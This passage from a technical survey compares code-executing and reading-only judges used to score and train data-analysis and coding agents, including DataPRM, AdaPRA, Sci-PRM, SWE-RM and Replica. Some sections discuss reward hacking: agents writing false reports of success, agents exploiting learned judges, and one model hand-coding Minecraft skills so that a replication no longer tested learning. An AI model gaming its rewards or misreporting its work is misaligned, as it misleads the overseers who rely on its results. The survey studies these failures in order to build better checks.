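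DataPRM is a small model with four billion parameters. For each step, it receives the question, the agent's work so far and its own earlier verdicts. It reasons about the step, writes code to probe it, reads the output and repeats this until it is ready to give a score and a short explanation. Two extra tools let it ask other models about images and documents, which is how it could discover that a risk zone is missing from a map.

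A probe that corrects the p-values would expose the mistake in the gene rollout, but DataPRM must first identify the need for that correction. A judge that missed it might recount the p-values below 0.05, get 1,012 again and treat the match as confirmation.

The score for a step takes one of three values:

- 1 if the step is sound and advances the analysis.
- 0.5 if it contains a correctable mistake, such as a wrong column name, and the resulting error message helps the agent fix it.
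- 0 if it contains a mistake from which the attempt can't recover.

The middle score keeps the gene rollout in a search that drops low-scoring attempts as it goes. With only 0 and 1 available, the KeyError would score 0, and the search could discard the rollout before the agent had printed the column names.

In training, the middle score matters most when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose one agent triggers the KeyError and then looks up the right column, while another raises no error but compares the wrong groups by using the "batch" column. On a two-value scale, both mistakes score 0. On DataPRM's scale, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0, so training favors looking at the data over guessing. When every answer is right, the middle score does less to soften the penalty for a KeyError. If two of four otherwise perfect rollouts contain one, GRPO's division by the standard deviation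 gives those two an advantage of −1 whether the error scored 0 or 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues also offer a formula for the three values:

R = 0.5 × G + 0.5 × I

G is 1 if the step makes progress towards the goal. I is 1 if the step's output changes what the agent should believe about the data by more than a small threshold. The KeyError makes no progress but is informative, so it gets 0.5. The formula reasonably motivates the scale but doesn't quite determine it. An uncorrected count of p-values also reveals something about the data, so it could get 0.5 under the formula, but it gets 0 under the written rule.

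### Where the judge's training labels come from

To train DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues collected scientific analysis files from GitHub, and experts revised and extended some of them. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, wrote most of the questions. A second large model, Qwen3-235B, attempted each question four times, and the researchers kept only the questions where its answers weren't all the same. If a question has a single right answer, disagreement means at least one attempt is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

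This filter would leave the judge with few examples of the mistakes that agents make every time. If all four attempts at the gene question had skipped the correction and answered 1,012, the researchers would have discarded the question.

Qwen3-235B made a first pass at labelling the steps and explaining the errors. Experts checked the resulting error categories, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used them as examples when it assigned the final scores. This process produced more than 7,000 training examples. In 100 spot checks, the model's labels matched the experts' 86 times. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.83. With only 100 checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 91%.

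### Four questions in 450

In the main test, Qwen3-235B made 4, 8 or 16 attempts at each of DABStep's 450 questions, and each judge picked one attempt per question. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the chosen attempt was right. The middle four rows are versions of DataPRM without the 0.5 score.

| How the attempt was chosen | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
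| DeepSeek-V3.2 as a reading judge | 33.11 | 35.33 | 36.89 |
| Majority vote | 34.66 | 37.11 | 38.00 |
| Reasons in words only | 33.78 | 36.67 | 38.89 |
| Several turns, can't run code | 34.00 | 37.11 | 38.89 |
| One turn, runs code | 36.22 | 38.22 | 39.77 |
| Several turns, runs code | 36.67 | 38.00 | 39.77 |
| Full DataPRM | 37.11 | 39.77 | 40.89 |

With 16 attempts, DataPRM got 184 questions right, 13 more than majority vote and 18 more than the DeepSeek judge. The version that only reasons in words already beat the DeepSeek judge by nine. Running code added four correct answers, and the middle score added five.

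Four questions are too few to show that running code helped here. Even if those were the only questions on which one judge was right and the other wrong, and the same judge was right all four times, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

The evidence is stronger with four attempts, where running code instead of reasoning in words raised the score from 33.78% to 36.67%, a gain of 13 questions. When both judges worked over several turns, the gain was 12. A net gain of 12 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the two judges' results differed on about 30 questions or fewer, but the paper doesn't report how many differed. With eight attempts, the multi-turn gain was again four questions.

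Qiu and colleagues kept 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks. With 16 attempts, DataPRM's success rate on these tasks was 25.64%, compared with 24.36% for the DeepSeek judge and 23.08% for majority vote. DataPRM therefore led the DeepSeek judge by one task and majority vote by two.

DataPRM has a clearer advantage over some earlier step judges, which got worse when they had more attempts to choose from. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a judge trained for mathematics, fell from 31.33% with 8 attempts to 29.11% with 16. A larger set of attempts contains more right answers, but also more wrong ones that the judge scores highly. This matters for training because reinforcement learning also searches for whatever the judge scores highly.

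### Training an agent on DataPRM's scores

Qiu and colleagues then used DataPRM to train a seven-billion-parameter agent. The reward gave equal weight to the outcome and the average step score. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the outcome, the researchers replaced that score with the outcome. The outcome therefore determined 62.5% of the reward in a four-step rollout.

Suppose DataPRM gives the gene rollout 0.5 for the KeyError and 1 for each of the next two steps. The wrong final answer sets the last score to 0, so the average is 0.625 and the total reward is about 0.31. The same rollout with the correction would have a total reward of about 0.94.

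The trained agent scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, higher than both an agent trained only by imitation and one trained only on outcomes. The share of questions it solved at least once in three tries also rose, while outcome training left that share unchanged.

The two training runs also differed in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its choices as it writes. With the outcome reward, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 updates and the reward stopped rising. With step scores added, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. These figures would correspond to picking the less likely option about 2.6% and 4.4% of the time if every choice were between two options, assuming entropy is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual. Low entropy can stall GRPO because rollouts that hardly differ tend to earn the same reward.

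Qiu and colleagues take the higher entropy as a sign of more thorough exploration, and the improvement over three tries supports this interpretation. The reward curves are weaker evidence. One of them includes DataPRM's scores, so it could rise because the agent got better at earning high scores from DataPRM, even if its analysis didn't improve. The experiment also didn't test a judge that couldn't run code, so it supports using step scores but doesn't show that the probes improved them.

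### A reviewer that inspects the agent's files

In one Kaggle competition, an agent had to sort voice clips into 12 commands. Its code used a wrong file path, so every test clip loaded as silence. The agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown" and saved the predictions, and its record contained no error message.

*ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a reviewer that caught the mistake. The reviewer opened the predictions file and found identical probabilities for every clip, a check that needs no reference answer. It then confirmed that the code was building paths to files that didn't exist and told the agent how to fix the paths.

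AdaPRA's reviewer is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agent it supervises is Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model. The agent makes five attempts at each competition and keeps its files between attempts. The reviewer steps in every 10 turns on easier competitions and every 20 on harder ones, and also when the agent tries to finish. It can read the agent's files but not change them, and it runs its checks in a separate workspace.

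The reviewer works from rubrics, which are written criteria such as whether the agent tried a stronger kind of model once its first one worked. Naik and colleagues wrote them by having a language model compare strong and weak past attempts at the same competition and extract 906 behaviours that might explain the results. They grouped 519 of these into 17 rubrics and added two by hand. The reviewer estimates how relevant each rubric is at the current stage and how likely the agent is to have satisfied it. The agent sees only the relevant rubrics that it has probably failed, with a suggested fix for each. The reviewer can also add rubrics for a particular competition.

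Another case in the paper is closer to the gene example. An agent predicting heat flux added a calibration step that lowered its average error from 0.073994 to 0.073592, but it measured the improvement on the same rows it had used to fit the calibration. The reviewer refitted the calibration on four-fifths of the data at a time and tested it on the rest. The error was 0.074386, higher than with no calibration, and the agent withdrew the change. The reviewer could have found the flaw in the method by reading the code, but had to run the test to find out that the calibration made the predictions worse.

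### Separating execution from criteria

Naik and colleagues then tested the reviewer without code execution, leaving it only the rubrics and the files. They measured performance by the agent's percentile among entrants on each competition's leaderboard. On 38 easier competitions, the average percentile of the agent's best attempt was 60.8 without a reviewer, 63.0 with one that only read and 69.0 with one that also ran code. On 54 harder competitions, the figures were 25.5, 31.8 and 36.1.

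The loss from removing code was statistically significant on the easier competitions (p = 0.012) but not on the harder ones (p = 0.077). The best attempt is also a generous measure, because identifying it requires leaderboard scores that the agent never sees. Average attempts divide the credit differently.

| Competitions | Measure | Points added by a reading reviewer | Further points from running code |
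|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Best of five attempts | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Easier | Average attempt | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Harder | Best of five attempts | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Harder | Average attempt | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Running code accounts for 73% of the reviewer's benefit in the first row but only 14% in the last, where its contribution is not statistically significant (p = 0.358). The average attempt is more relevant to training because reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. On that measure, a reviewer that read without running code provided roughly two-thirds of the benefit on the easier competitions and six-sevenths on the harder ones.

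The reviewer that could run code also worked longer, taking 142 turns per attempt on the easier competitions compared with 90 for the one that only read, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of running code. Running code also changed which criteria the reviewer wrote. Checks on whether the predictions look sensible, such as whether they vary as much as the quantity being predicted, made up 35% of the rubrics it added on the easier competitions. Without code, they made up 3%, probably because a reviewer has little reason to write a criterion that it can't measure.

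A precise measurement can also serve a bad criterion. In a competition to predict the strength of concrete, the reviewer added a rubric requiring the predictions' standard deviation to be at least 80% of the true values'. It measured 66%, correctly, and told the agent to fix this. But good predictions are normally less spread out than the truth, because they leave out whatever the model can't explain. If predictions are well calibrated:

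spread ratio = √(1 − (error / standard deviation of the true values)²)

The agent's typical error was about 12.1 and the standard deviation of the true values was 16.4, so the expected ratio is about 0.68. Reaching 0.80 would have required an error near 9.8. The agent gave more weight to extreme samples, which raised the ratio to 0.68 and made the error slightly worse. It still failed the rubric at every review for the rest of that attempt and all of the next, including the final review of its best result, which reached the 90.6th percentile.

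DataPRM gives further evidence that running code isn't enough. When Naik and colleagues replaced the reviewer with it, the average percentile of the best attempt was 54.6 on the easier competitions and 23.1 on the harder ones, below the 60.8 and 25.5 of an agent with no supervision. DataPRM did raise the share of attempts with a valid submission, from 84.5% to 100% on the easier competitions and from 64.8% to 79.3% on the harder ones.

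The most likely reason is that DataPRM's criteria don't fit the task. It judges whether each step is correct, but agents in these competitions often fail by settling for the first model that works, and every step of such an attempt can be correct. It also gave zero to some steps that repeated an approach from an earlier attempt, though repeating one may be sensible.

DataPRM had other disadvantages in the test. It is a far smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its training left out tasks that involve building predictive models. Qiu and colleagues designed it to score finished attempts, so Naik and colleagues had to adapt it to interrupt an agent at work. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about how well it would provide rewards for ordinary data analysis.

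The two sets of ablations suggest that better criteria and a better reviewing procedure account for most of the typical gain. Running code adds a smaller amount, about 1 to 3 percentage points on DABStep and 1 to 6 percentile points in the competitions. It helps most in cases like the silent clips, where the record contains no sign of the mistake, and an average over many tasks understates its benefit in those cases.

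### From advice to rewards

AdaPRA's reviewer advises an agent while it works, without training the model. Naik and colleagues list training on its feedback as future work, so the percentile gains from its advice don't show how well it would work as a reward. Advice gives the agent more information than a reward does. The warning about the silent clips identified the broken path, so the agent could fix it immediately. A low reward would only have made that rollout less likely, and the model would have had to find the right path on its own in another rollout.

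A judge's ability to detect mistakes carries over from giving advice to producing rewards, since a check that finds identical predictions can lower a reward as easily as it can trigger a warning. Bad criteria carry over too, and they may do more harm in training. An agent can ignore advice, and the concrete rubric only wasted some turns. If the same rubric had been part of a reward, it would have favored overly spread-out predictions in every group of rollouts.

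A reward also has to withstand an agent that learns to write convincing reports. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) warns that a judge that accepts an agent's claims at face value may reward false reports of success. It presents SAURON, which checks those claims against the agent's files and action log. In a test with deliberately inserted failures, SAURON caught 97% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound attempts. If its verdicts were used as a pass-or-fail reward, those rates would give a Youden's index of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect checker. But inserted failures may be easier to catch than the ones agents produce on their own, and training would push an agent toward the failures SAURON misses.

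Inspecting the results directly can matter more than reading the record well. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of scoring agents that operate desktop software. One uses a language model that first picks out the most relevant steps in the record, and the other uses a program that inspects the application's final state. The program matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and the language model matched them on 95. The agents' mistakes were typically tiny on screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. The program was written for a task with a known goal, which is an advantage that a judge of open-ended analysis lacks.

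Making a code-running judge stricter can also make it reject more correct programs. *Beyond the Verdict* describes a version of ARBITER's training with an extra penalty for accepting wrong programs. The paper reports that precision on a set of hard problems rose from 77.78% to 80.98%, while recall fell from 76.67% to 62.86%. If these figures refer to accepted programs, a reward based on the stricter judge would miss 37% of correct programs, up from 23%, while the share of rewarded programs that are wrong would fall only from 22% to 19%.

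*Agent World Model* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on training. It compares three kinds of reward for agents that use software tools in artificial environments. Rewards from a language model that read only the agent's record gave the weakest results. Rewards from code that compared the database before and after the task did better, but the code sometimes rejected good work when the environment was faulty. At all three model sizes, the best results came when a language model was given the code's findings and set the reward. Unlike the DataPRM and AdaPRA ablations, this experiment tests execution evidence as a training reward, though the tasks were not data analysis and the judge did not write its own probes.

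## Learned judges used in place of execution

Some scientific tools are too slow to run every time a trainer needs a score. One example is BLAST, which searches large databases for proteins similar to a given one. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the typical delay for such tools at one to five minutes per call. They propose running the tools once, while preparing data to train a judge. The judge then scores the agent's steps by reading them.

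How many runs a learned judge saves depends on the agent. An agent that works in steps has to run its code anyway to plan what to do next, so a judge that only reads saves just the extra runs that a check or a probe would need. If the agent writes a whole program at once and never sees the output, the judge can save every run.

### Labels from code that ran once

Zhao and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 attempts at questions from biology, chemistry, physics and other sciences to train their judge, Sci-PRM. Large commercial models wrote the attempts, calling Python libraries and web search. The system ran each call, then used a two-stage process to label every step as sound or unsound.

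The first stage catches technical failures by marking a step as unsound if its search returns nothing, or if its code raises an error or runs for more than 300 seconds. In the second stage, which resembles Gan and colleagues' labelling, a model writes endings from a step, and the step counts as sound only if enough of them reach the known answer. During these endings, another model checks whether the agent chose a suitable tool, gave it the right inputs and used its output correctly.

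The first stage would mark the KeyError in the gene rollout as unsound, although the error did no harm and DataPRM would give it half credit. The uncorrected count would pass the first stage because it runs, but the second stage should catch it because the endings would not reach the known answer. However, if the model that writes the endings always left out the correction, every ending would be wrong, and even the sound second step would be labeled bad.

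The time limit may also have distorted some labels. In the paper's speed test on biology questions, running the tools took 283 seconds on average, close to the 300-second limit. Some correct calls probably ran past the limit, so the judge may have learned to treat slow methods as mistakes.

### Speed against accuracy

The speed test compares three judges on biology steps that call a tool. The last row is calculated from the share of these steps that were sound, which was only about 25%.

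| Judge | Time per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, reading only | 0.72 s | 51% |
| Sci-PRM, reading only | 0.76 s | 76% |
| Untrained model with execution | 283 s | 86% |
| Always answering "unsound" | none | 75% |

Sci-PRM is hundreds of times faster than execution but barely more accurate than a judge that always gives the same answer. Accuracy is misleading here, though, because a judge that rejects everything gives every step the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from it.

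Youden's index is more informative. Across all tool steps in the main test, Sci-PRM accepted 67% of the sound ones, and its reported precision implies it also accepted 27% of the unsound ones. That gives an index of 0.40, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.26 before training. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model that Zhao and colleagues used to write many of the training attempts, also scored 0.40.

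Execution's advantage in the speed test comes partly from the labels, which count every crash and timeout as unsound. A judge that sees the result of the run therefore already has part of the answer. The paper also reports the size of the advantage inconsistently, as 86% in its table and 81% in its text.

### Choosing attempts and training an agent

Zhao and colleagues then used Sci-PRM to choose the best of eight attempts and to provide rewards for training the agent with GRPO. The table gives scores on four sets of science questions. In the outcome column, the reward depended only on the final answer.

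| Questions | One attempt | Most common of 8 | Sci-PRM's choice of 8 | Trained on outcomes | Trained with Sci-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science (MSEarth) | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Lab protocols (BioProBench) | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemistry (ChemBench) | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Molecules (Mol-Instructions) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 44.2 | 40.2 | 54.6 |

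On each set, choosing among eight attempts with Sci-PRM was about two points more accurate than taking the most common answer. At least one of the eight was right far more often than the one Sci-PRM chose, for example on 56.7% of the Mol-Instructions questions, so Sci-PRM achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

Training with Sci-PRM scored 14 points higher than training with the outcome reward on Mol-Instructions, and between 1 and 4 points higher elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues attribute the large gain to the long chains of reasoning that Mol-Instructions questions need, which a single reward for the answer does little to correct. The experiment supports scoring steps as well as answers, but no run used live execution as the reward, so it doesn't show how much an agent loses when the reward is computed without running its code.

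Sci-PRM's gains also provide little evidence of how well it would judge unfamiliar work. Its training data included questions from MSEarth and Mol-Instructions, and the chemistry data came from a similar benchmark. The smallest gain was on BioProBench, which wasn't in the training data.

### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

Research on software engineering has looked more closely at what a judge needs in order to train an agent. The agent typically receives a bug report and must change the program so that failing tests pass. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM* that such tests are often too specific, or even unrelated to the bug. The tests also give only a pass or a fail, so they can't rank two attempts that both pass or both fail.

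SWE-RM, a learned judge, takes the full record of an attempt and the final code change as input and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the agent fixed the bug. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers trained it on about 100,000 attempts that they had labelled by running the tests. Using it to choose among 32 attempts per task raised one agent's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger agent's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

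While developing their judge, Shum and colleagues compared two early versions that were almost equally good at choosing attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the judges were used to provide rewards, training went smoothly with the first but collapsed with the second.

Choosing the best attempt depends only on which score is highest, whereas GRPO uses every score to compute advantages. Suppose one of four attempts is right, and a judge gives it 0.9 and each wrong attempt 0.1. The advantages are +1.7 for the right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. A second judge gives the same scores, except that one wrong attempt gets 0.85. The right attempt would still be chosen, but its advantage falls to +1.1 and that wrong attempt's rises to +0.9, so training reinforces both.

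Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measures. The first is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The second is calibration, or how closely scores match actual success rates. If a judge gives 100 attempts a score of 0.9 and only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.3. The researchers calculate the overall calibration error by sorting attempts into ten bands by score and averaging this gap across the bands, weighted by the number of attempts in each. The judge that worked had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other and a calibration error about a third as large.

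Calibration and AUC can help flag a poor judge, but good results on both don't guarantee that its scores can train an agent. Suppose an agent solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard task 10% of the time. A judge that gives every attempt at the easy task 0.9 and every attempt at the hard task 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.90, higher than SWE-RM's 0.77 to 0.78. But the agent would learn nothing from these scores, because GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, and those all have the same score.

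This example also contradicts the paper's theoretical claim that a perfectly calibrated judge gives the same average update as the true outcomes. Perfect calibration is not always necessary, either. A judge that halved every score would be badly calibrated, but if its scores were the whole reward, dividing by the standard deviation would restore the same advantages. Training most needs scores that clearly separate right from wrong attempts at each task. Shum and colleagues show scores for eight randomly chosen tasks, where the first judge separated the two groups and the second mixed them.

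The comparison can't show which weakness caused the collapse, because the second judge was worse on both measures and was also trained on a narrower set of attempts with a higher share of failures.

### Predicting the result of a script

*SWE-RM* still runs the agent's code while it works. Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPER*, removed execution from the reinforcement-learning stage altogether. Their model reads the description of a Python project and writes one script to install everything the project needs. A real check would run every script in its own isolated container. Instead, GPT-4.1 reads the script and predicts whether it would finish without an error, and how many of the project's imports (references to other software) would remain unresolved. The reward is:

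- −1 if there is no script
- 0 if GPT-4.1 predicts that the script fails
- otherwise 1 minus 0.01 for each predicted unresolved import, with a minimum of 0

The researchers then ran the finished scripts for 329 projects. A script succeeded only if it finished normally and left no import unresolved. The table gives averages over five attempts.

| Training of the eight-billion-parameter model | Finished normally | Fully succeeded |
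|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2.6 |
| Predicted rewards only | 124 | 11.8 |
| Imitation only | 137 | 13.0 |
| Imitation, then predicted rewards | 146 | 19 |

On 96 projects kept out of training, predicted rewards alone raised the average number of successes from 0.2 to 3.8, and imitation and predicted rewards together raised it to 5.2. GPT-5 achieved 7.4. The imitation stage still depended on execution, because the researchers kept only example scripts that had finished normally.

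With predicted rewards alone, 89 more scripts finished normally, but only nine more fully succeeded. The reward's scale probably contributed to this difference. A script that leaves 20 imports unresolved fails the real test but still earns 0.8 if GPT-4.1's prediction is right.

Kovrigin and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4.1's predictions matched real runs. They found two other OpenAI models less reliable as judges. Giving the judge more information about the project, or tools to explore it, made no noticeable difference. They expect real execution to work better as a reward but didn't test this.

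### When the agent leaves the judge's training data

As training changes the agent, its attempts become less like the ones the judge learned from. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) measured how well judges perform under several such changes. Their judge reads a programming problem and two to five programs, exactly one of which passes all the tests, and must pick that one without running any of them. In its training data, the programs came from weaker models, and the wrong ones passed at most half of the tests.

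The largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, picked correctly 88% of the time on new problems of the same kind. Accuracy was 84% both when stronger models had written the programs and when the researchers edited correct programs to look worse and wrong ones to look better. It fell to 67% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests. Guessing would be right about 32% of the time.

That last drop matters most for training, because an improving agent's mistakes tend to become harder to spot. The test is also easier than real training in one respect, since the judge can rely on one program being right, while a GRPO group may contain no correct programs.

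The researchers also removed one part of the judge's training at a time to find out what made it robust. The figures are average accuracy over the four kinds of test.

| How the judge learned | 1.5 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44% | 81% |
| From a fixed set of answers, not fresh ones of its own | 21% | 74% |
| From its correct answers only | 32% | 67% |
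| Without long reasoning | 35% | 54% |

Fresh answers mattered most for the small judge, while long reasoning mattered most for the large one. The last row overstates the effect of reasoning style because the judges in that row could write only a quarter as much text. With equal length limits, the gap for the large judge was 8 points instead of 26. Learning from wrong answers helped at both sizes, and without it the large judge's training became unstable.

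Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not use their judges to train a program-writing model, and they warn that such a model might learn to exploit the judges. Ma's over-optimized validity judge is an example of this risk, which a fixed test set can't measure. In Shum and colleagues' experiments, judges trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could choose worse as the number of candidates grew. An earlier step judge had the same problem on DABStep.

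Some judgements also depend on facts that a judge may not have learned. Sci-PRM checks whether a paper cited by an agent is real and matches its identification number. It rejected 88% of the false citations but accepted only 54% of the real ones. It can't reliably recognize a paper published after its training. Looking up the number in a public register would settle most such cases quickly, so it makes little sense to replace execution with a learned judge here.

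### Judging a replicated experiment

A learned judge can also assess work for which no simple test exists. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks in which an agent must recreate one figure from a research paper. The agent receives the paper without that figure and has one hour and a seventh of a GPU. This is often too little to repeat the original experiment, so the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim.

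Comparing the new figure with the original would not be a good enough reward. In one task, the original experiment tested whether an agent could learn and reuse skills in Minecraft. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the necessary skills into the program by hand, so the experiment no longer tested learning.

The judge is GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent with a list of criteria that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for each task. The criteria cover the figure's appearance, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the paper's method, use of the available computing time and honesty. The judge can see the original figure, the agent's files and the full record of the agent's work. It can also run code with the same computing resources as the agent, but it has only ten minutes, so it can rerun only parts of an experiment that used the agent's full hour. Because running code is optional, the judge is closer to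 AdaPRA's reviewer than to Sci-PRM.

Falck and colleagues used the judge's scores to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that can delegate programming to GPT-5.5. In the later stages, they averaged three scores for each rollout and had the judge distribute credit among the agent's turns. When they removed this credit assignment from a late version, training collapsed after about 50 updates.

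According to the judge, Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks, which came from different fields. But Faraday was trained with the same judge, so part of its lead could reflect the judge's particular preferences.

The researchers compared those preferences with people's. In the first study, 19 participants, most of whom had or were working towards doctorates, ranked six attempts at each of ten tasks. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The next column converts tau to the share of pairs ranked in the same order, assuming no ties.

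| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with itself on a second run | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge with a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge with a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The simpler judge used the same general instructions for every task. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, people sided with the judge that used tailored criteria 63% of the time, a preference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The researchers chose tasks on which the judges disagreed, so agreement with people may be higher on ordinary tasks.

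Falck and colleagues emphasize that their judge is consistent, which makes the reward less noisy. But its judgments match each other far more than they match people's, so some of its consistent preferences may be mistakes. Averaging three scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct those mistakes.

In the second study, people ranked attempts by all three agents on tasks where the judge had put Faraday well ahead. They placed Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, compared with about 14 expected by chance, so the judge's strong preferences are informative. As the researchers acknowledge, the study doesn't show that people prefer Faraday overall, because it left out the tasks on which the judge rated the agents about equally or preferred another agent.

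### Execution and reading compared

The table compares checks that run code with judges that only read.

| | Running code | Reading judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Catches crashes and whatever the tests measure, but misses other silent errors | Can assess method and written conclusions, but misses mistakes that leave no sign in the record |
| Noise | Usually gives the same result each time, including the same mistakes | Scores can vary between runs, and some errors are systematic |
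| Cost per score | Under a second for simple tests, but 283 seconds in Zhao and colleagues' biology test | 0.76 seconds for Sci-PRM, plus the cost of training it |
| Resistance to exploitation | Good if the tests are thorough and the agent can't change them | Weaker, especially as the agent's work becomes unfamiliar |
| Reference answer | Needed for most tests of correctness, but not for checks such as shuffling labels | Not always needed for scoring, but often needed to label training data |

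Sci-PRM and SWE-RM can score work without a reference answer only because their training data was already labelled using execution and known answers. These models suit fields where many similar problems have been solved. A new kind of analysis with no trusted answers would provide no basis for labelling training examples.

### Combining tests and judges

Shum and colleagues got their best training results by adding SWE-RM's score, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward from the tests. An attempt that passes the tests gets 1 point plus the score. One that fails gets the score alone, and one that never finishes gets the score minus 0.5. A passing attempt therefore never gets a lower reward than a failing one, and SWE-RM's score ranks attempts with the same test result.

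| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live | Multilingual tasks | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Judge only | – | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests and judge | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Poorly calibrated judge | – | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 of 500 tasks and could be partly luck, but combining the judge with the tests also did best on the other sets. The judge alone roughly matched the tests on the three sets where the table gives its score. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent improved faster at first with the judge alone but finished behind the combination, probably because nothing corrected the judge's mistakes. Using a bad judge hurt performance far more than using no judge.

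When every attempt in a group fails, the combined reward still depends entirely on the judge. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies even tiny differences between the judge's scores. This gives the agent something to learn from on hard tasks, but if the differences are noise, the agent learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences in quality. A trainer could reduce this risk by skipping the division in such groups.

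*Agent World Model* instead let the judge make the final decision, which suits tasks where the programmed checks are sometimes wrong. In Shum and colleagues' version, the tests take priority over the judge, so an attempt that fails a faulty test can't score as high as one that passes.

For slow scientific tools, a judge could also select which calls to run. At the error rates calculated above, running only the calls that Sci-PRM accepts would skip about 62% of all calls, including a third of the sound ones. That is a serious drawback if the agent needs their output to continue.

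Another option is to have the judge score every step and run the code for a random sample of steps to check its scores. If a check takes 283 seconds, checking 5% of steps adds an average of 14 seconds per step. The sample would show whether the judge's error rates were getting worse as the agent changed, and the newly labelled steps could be used to retrain the judge. None of these papers tested this. The check would also have to test more than whether the code ran.

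## Audits of analyses that ran but were wrong

Anyone checking a sample of an agent's steps must first decide what counts as wrong in an analysis that ran. Researchers who audit agents' completed attempts face the same question, and their figures show how often analyses run but are wrong. These audits don't involve training the agents.

### Wrong answers from runs that looked normal

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that reviews its own plan and results as it works. The agent was given 1,054 tasks: 104 from KramaBench, where it must first find the right files in a large collection; 500 from DA-Code, which covers data cleaning, machine learning and data exploration; and 450 from DABStep. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. On 405 of those, it delivered a result with no sign that anything had gone wrong. It delivered nothing on 84 tasks.

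The 405 silent errors make up 70% of the zero scores, 42% of the results that DS-STAR delivered and 38% of all tasks. The 42% figure is the most useful for someone deciding whether to trust a delivered result. The 42% and 38% figures are probably too low, because the audit left out runs that earned partial credit, and some of those must have contained silent errors.

Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one main category. The most common was wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong files or rows, which affected 17.6% of delivered results. Wrong transformations, such as a faulty merge of two tables, affected 12.4%. The other categories were wrong calculations, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data. The runs were identified as failures by the benchmarks' own scoring, but Yan and colleagues don't explain who categorized the errors or how consistently. The breakdown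 is therefore less certain than the failures.

In one example, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the tables without specifying which rows matched, so the database paired every row of one with every row of the other. The result was a well-formed table with 25 rows instead of five.

### Turning a silent error into an error message

Yan and colleagues built RADAR to catch such mistakes while the agent is still working. The agent submits each operation in a structured form that specifies its input tables, code and output. RADAR records what it has observed about each table, including the columns, the number of rows and any values it has listed. Before running a database query, it checks the query against this record.

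RADAR detects that the two rankings are five-row tables with no rule for pairing their rows. It blocks the query and requests a rule, and the agent then pairs the rows by rank.

Another check covers filters. Suppose an agent selects the rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The query would run and return nothing. RADAR rejects it, but only if it has already listed every value in the column:

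0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here d is the number of distinct values in the column, L is the list RADAR produced, set(L) is L without duplicates, and τ is the maximum list length. If RADAR has only a preview of the column, "United States" might appear further down, so it lets the query run. When a query returns no rows, RADAR reports the information it has about the filter and leaves the decision to the agent, since an empty result can be correct.

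These messages alert the agent to a silent error early enough to fix it, as happens with grounding errors like the KeyError in the gene rollout.

The table compares DS-STAR with three versions of RADAR, all using the same language model. The version without early inspection receives only file names and similar details before it starts the analysis. The benchmark scores are percentages.

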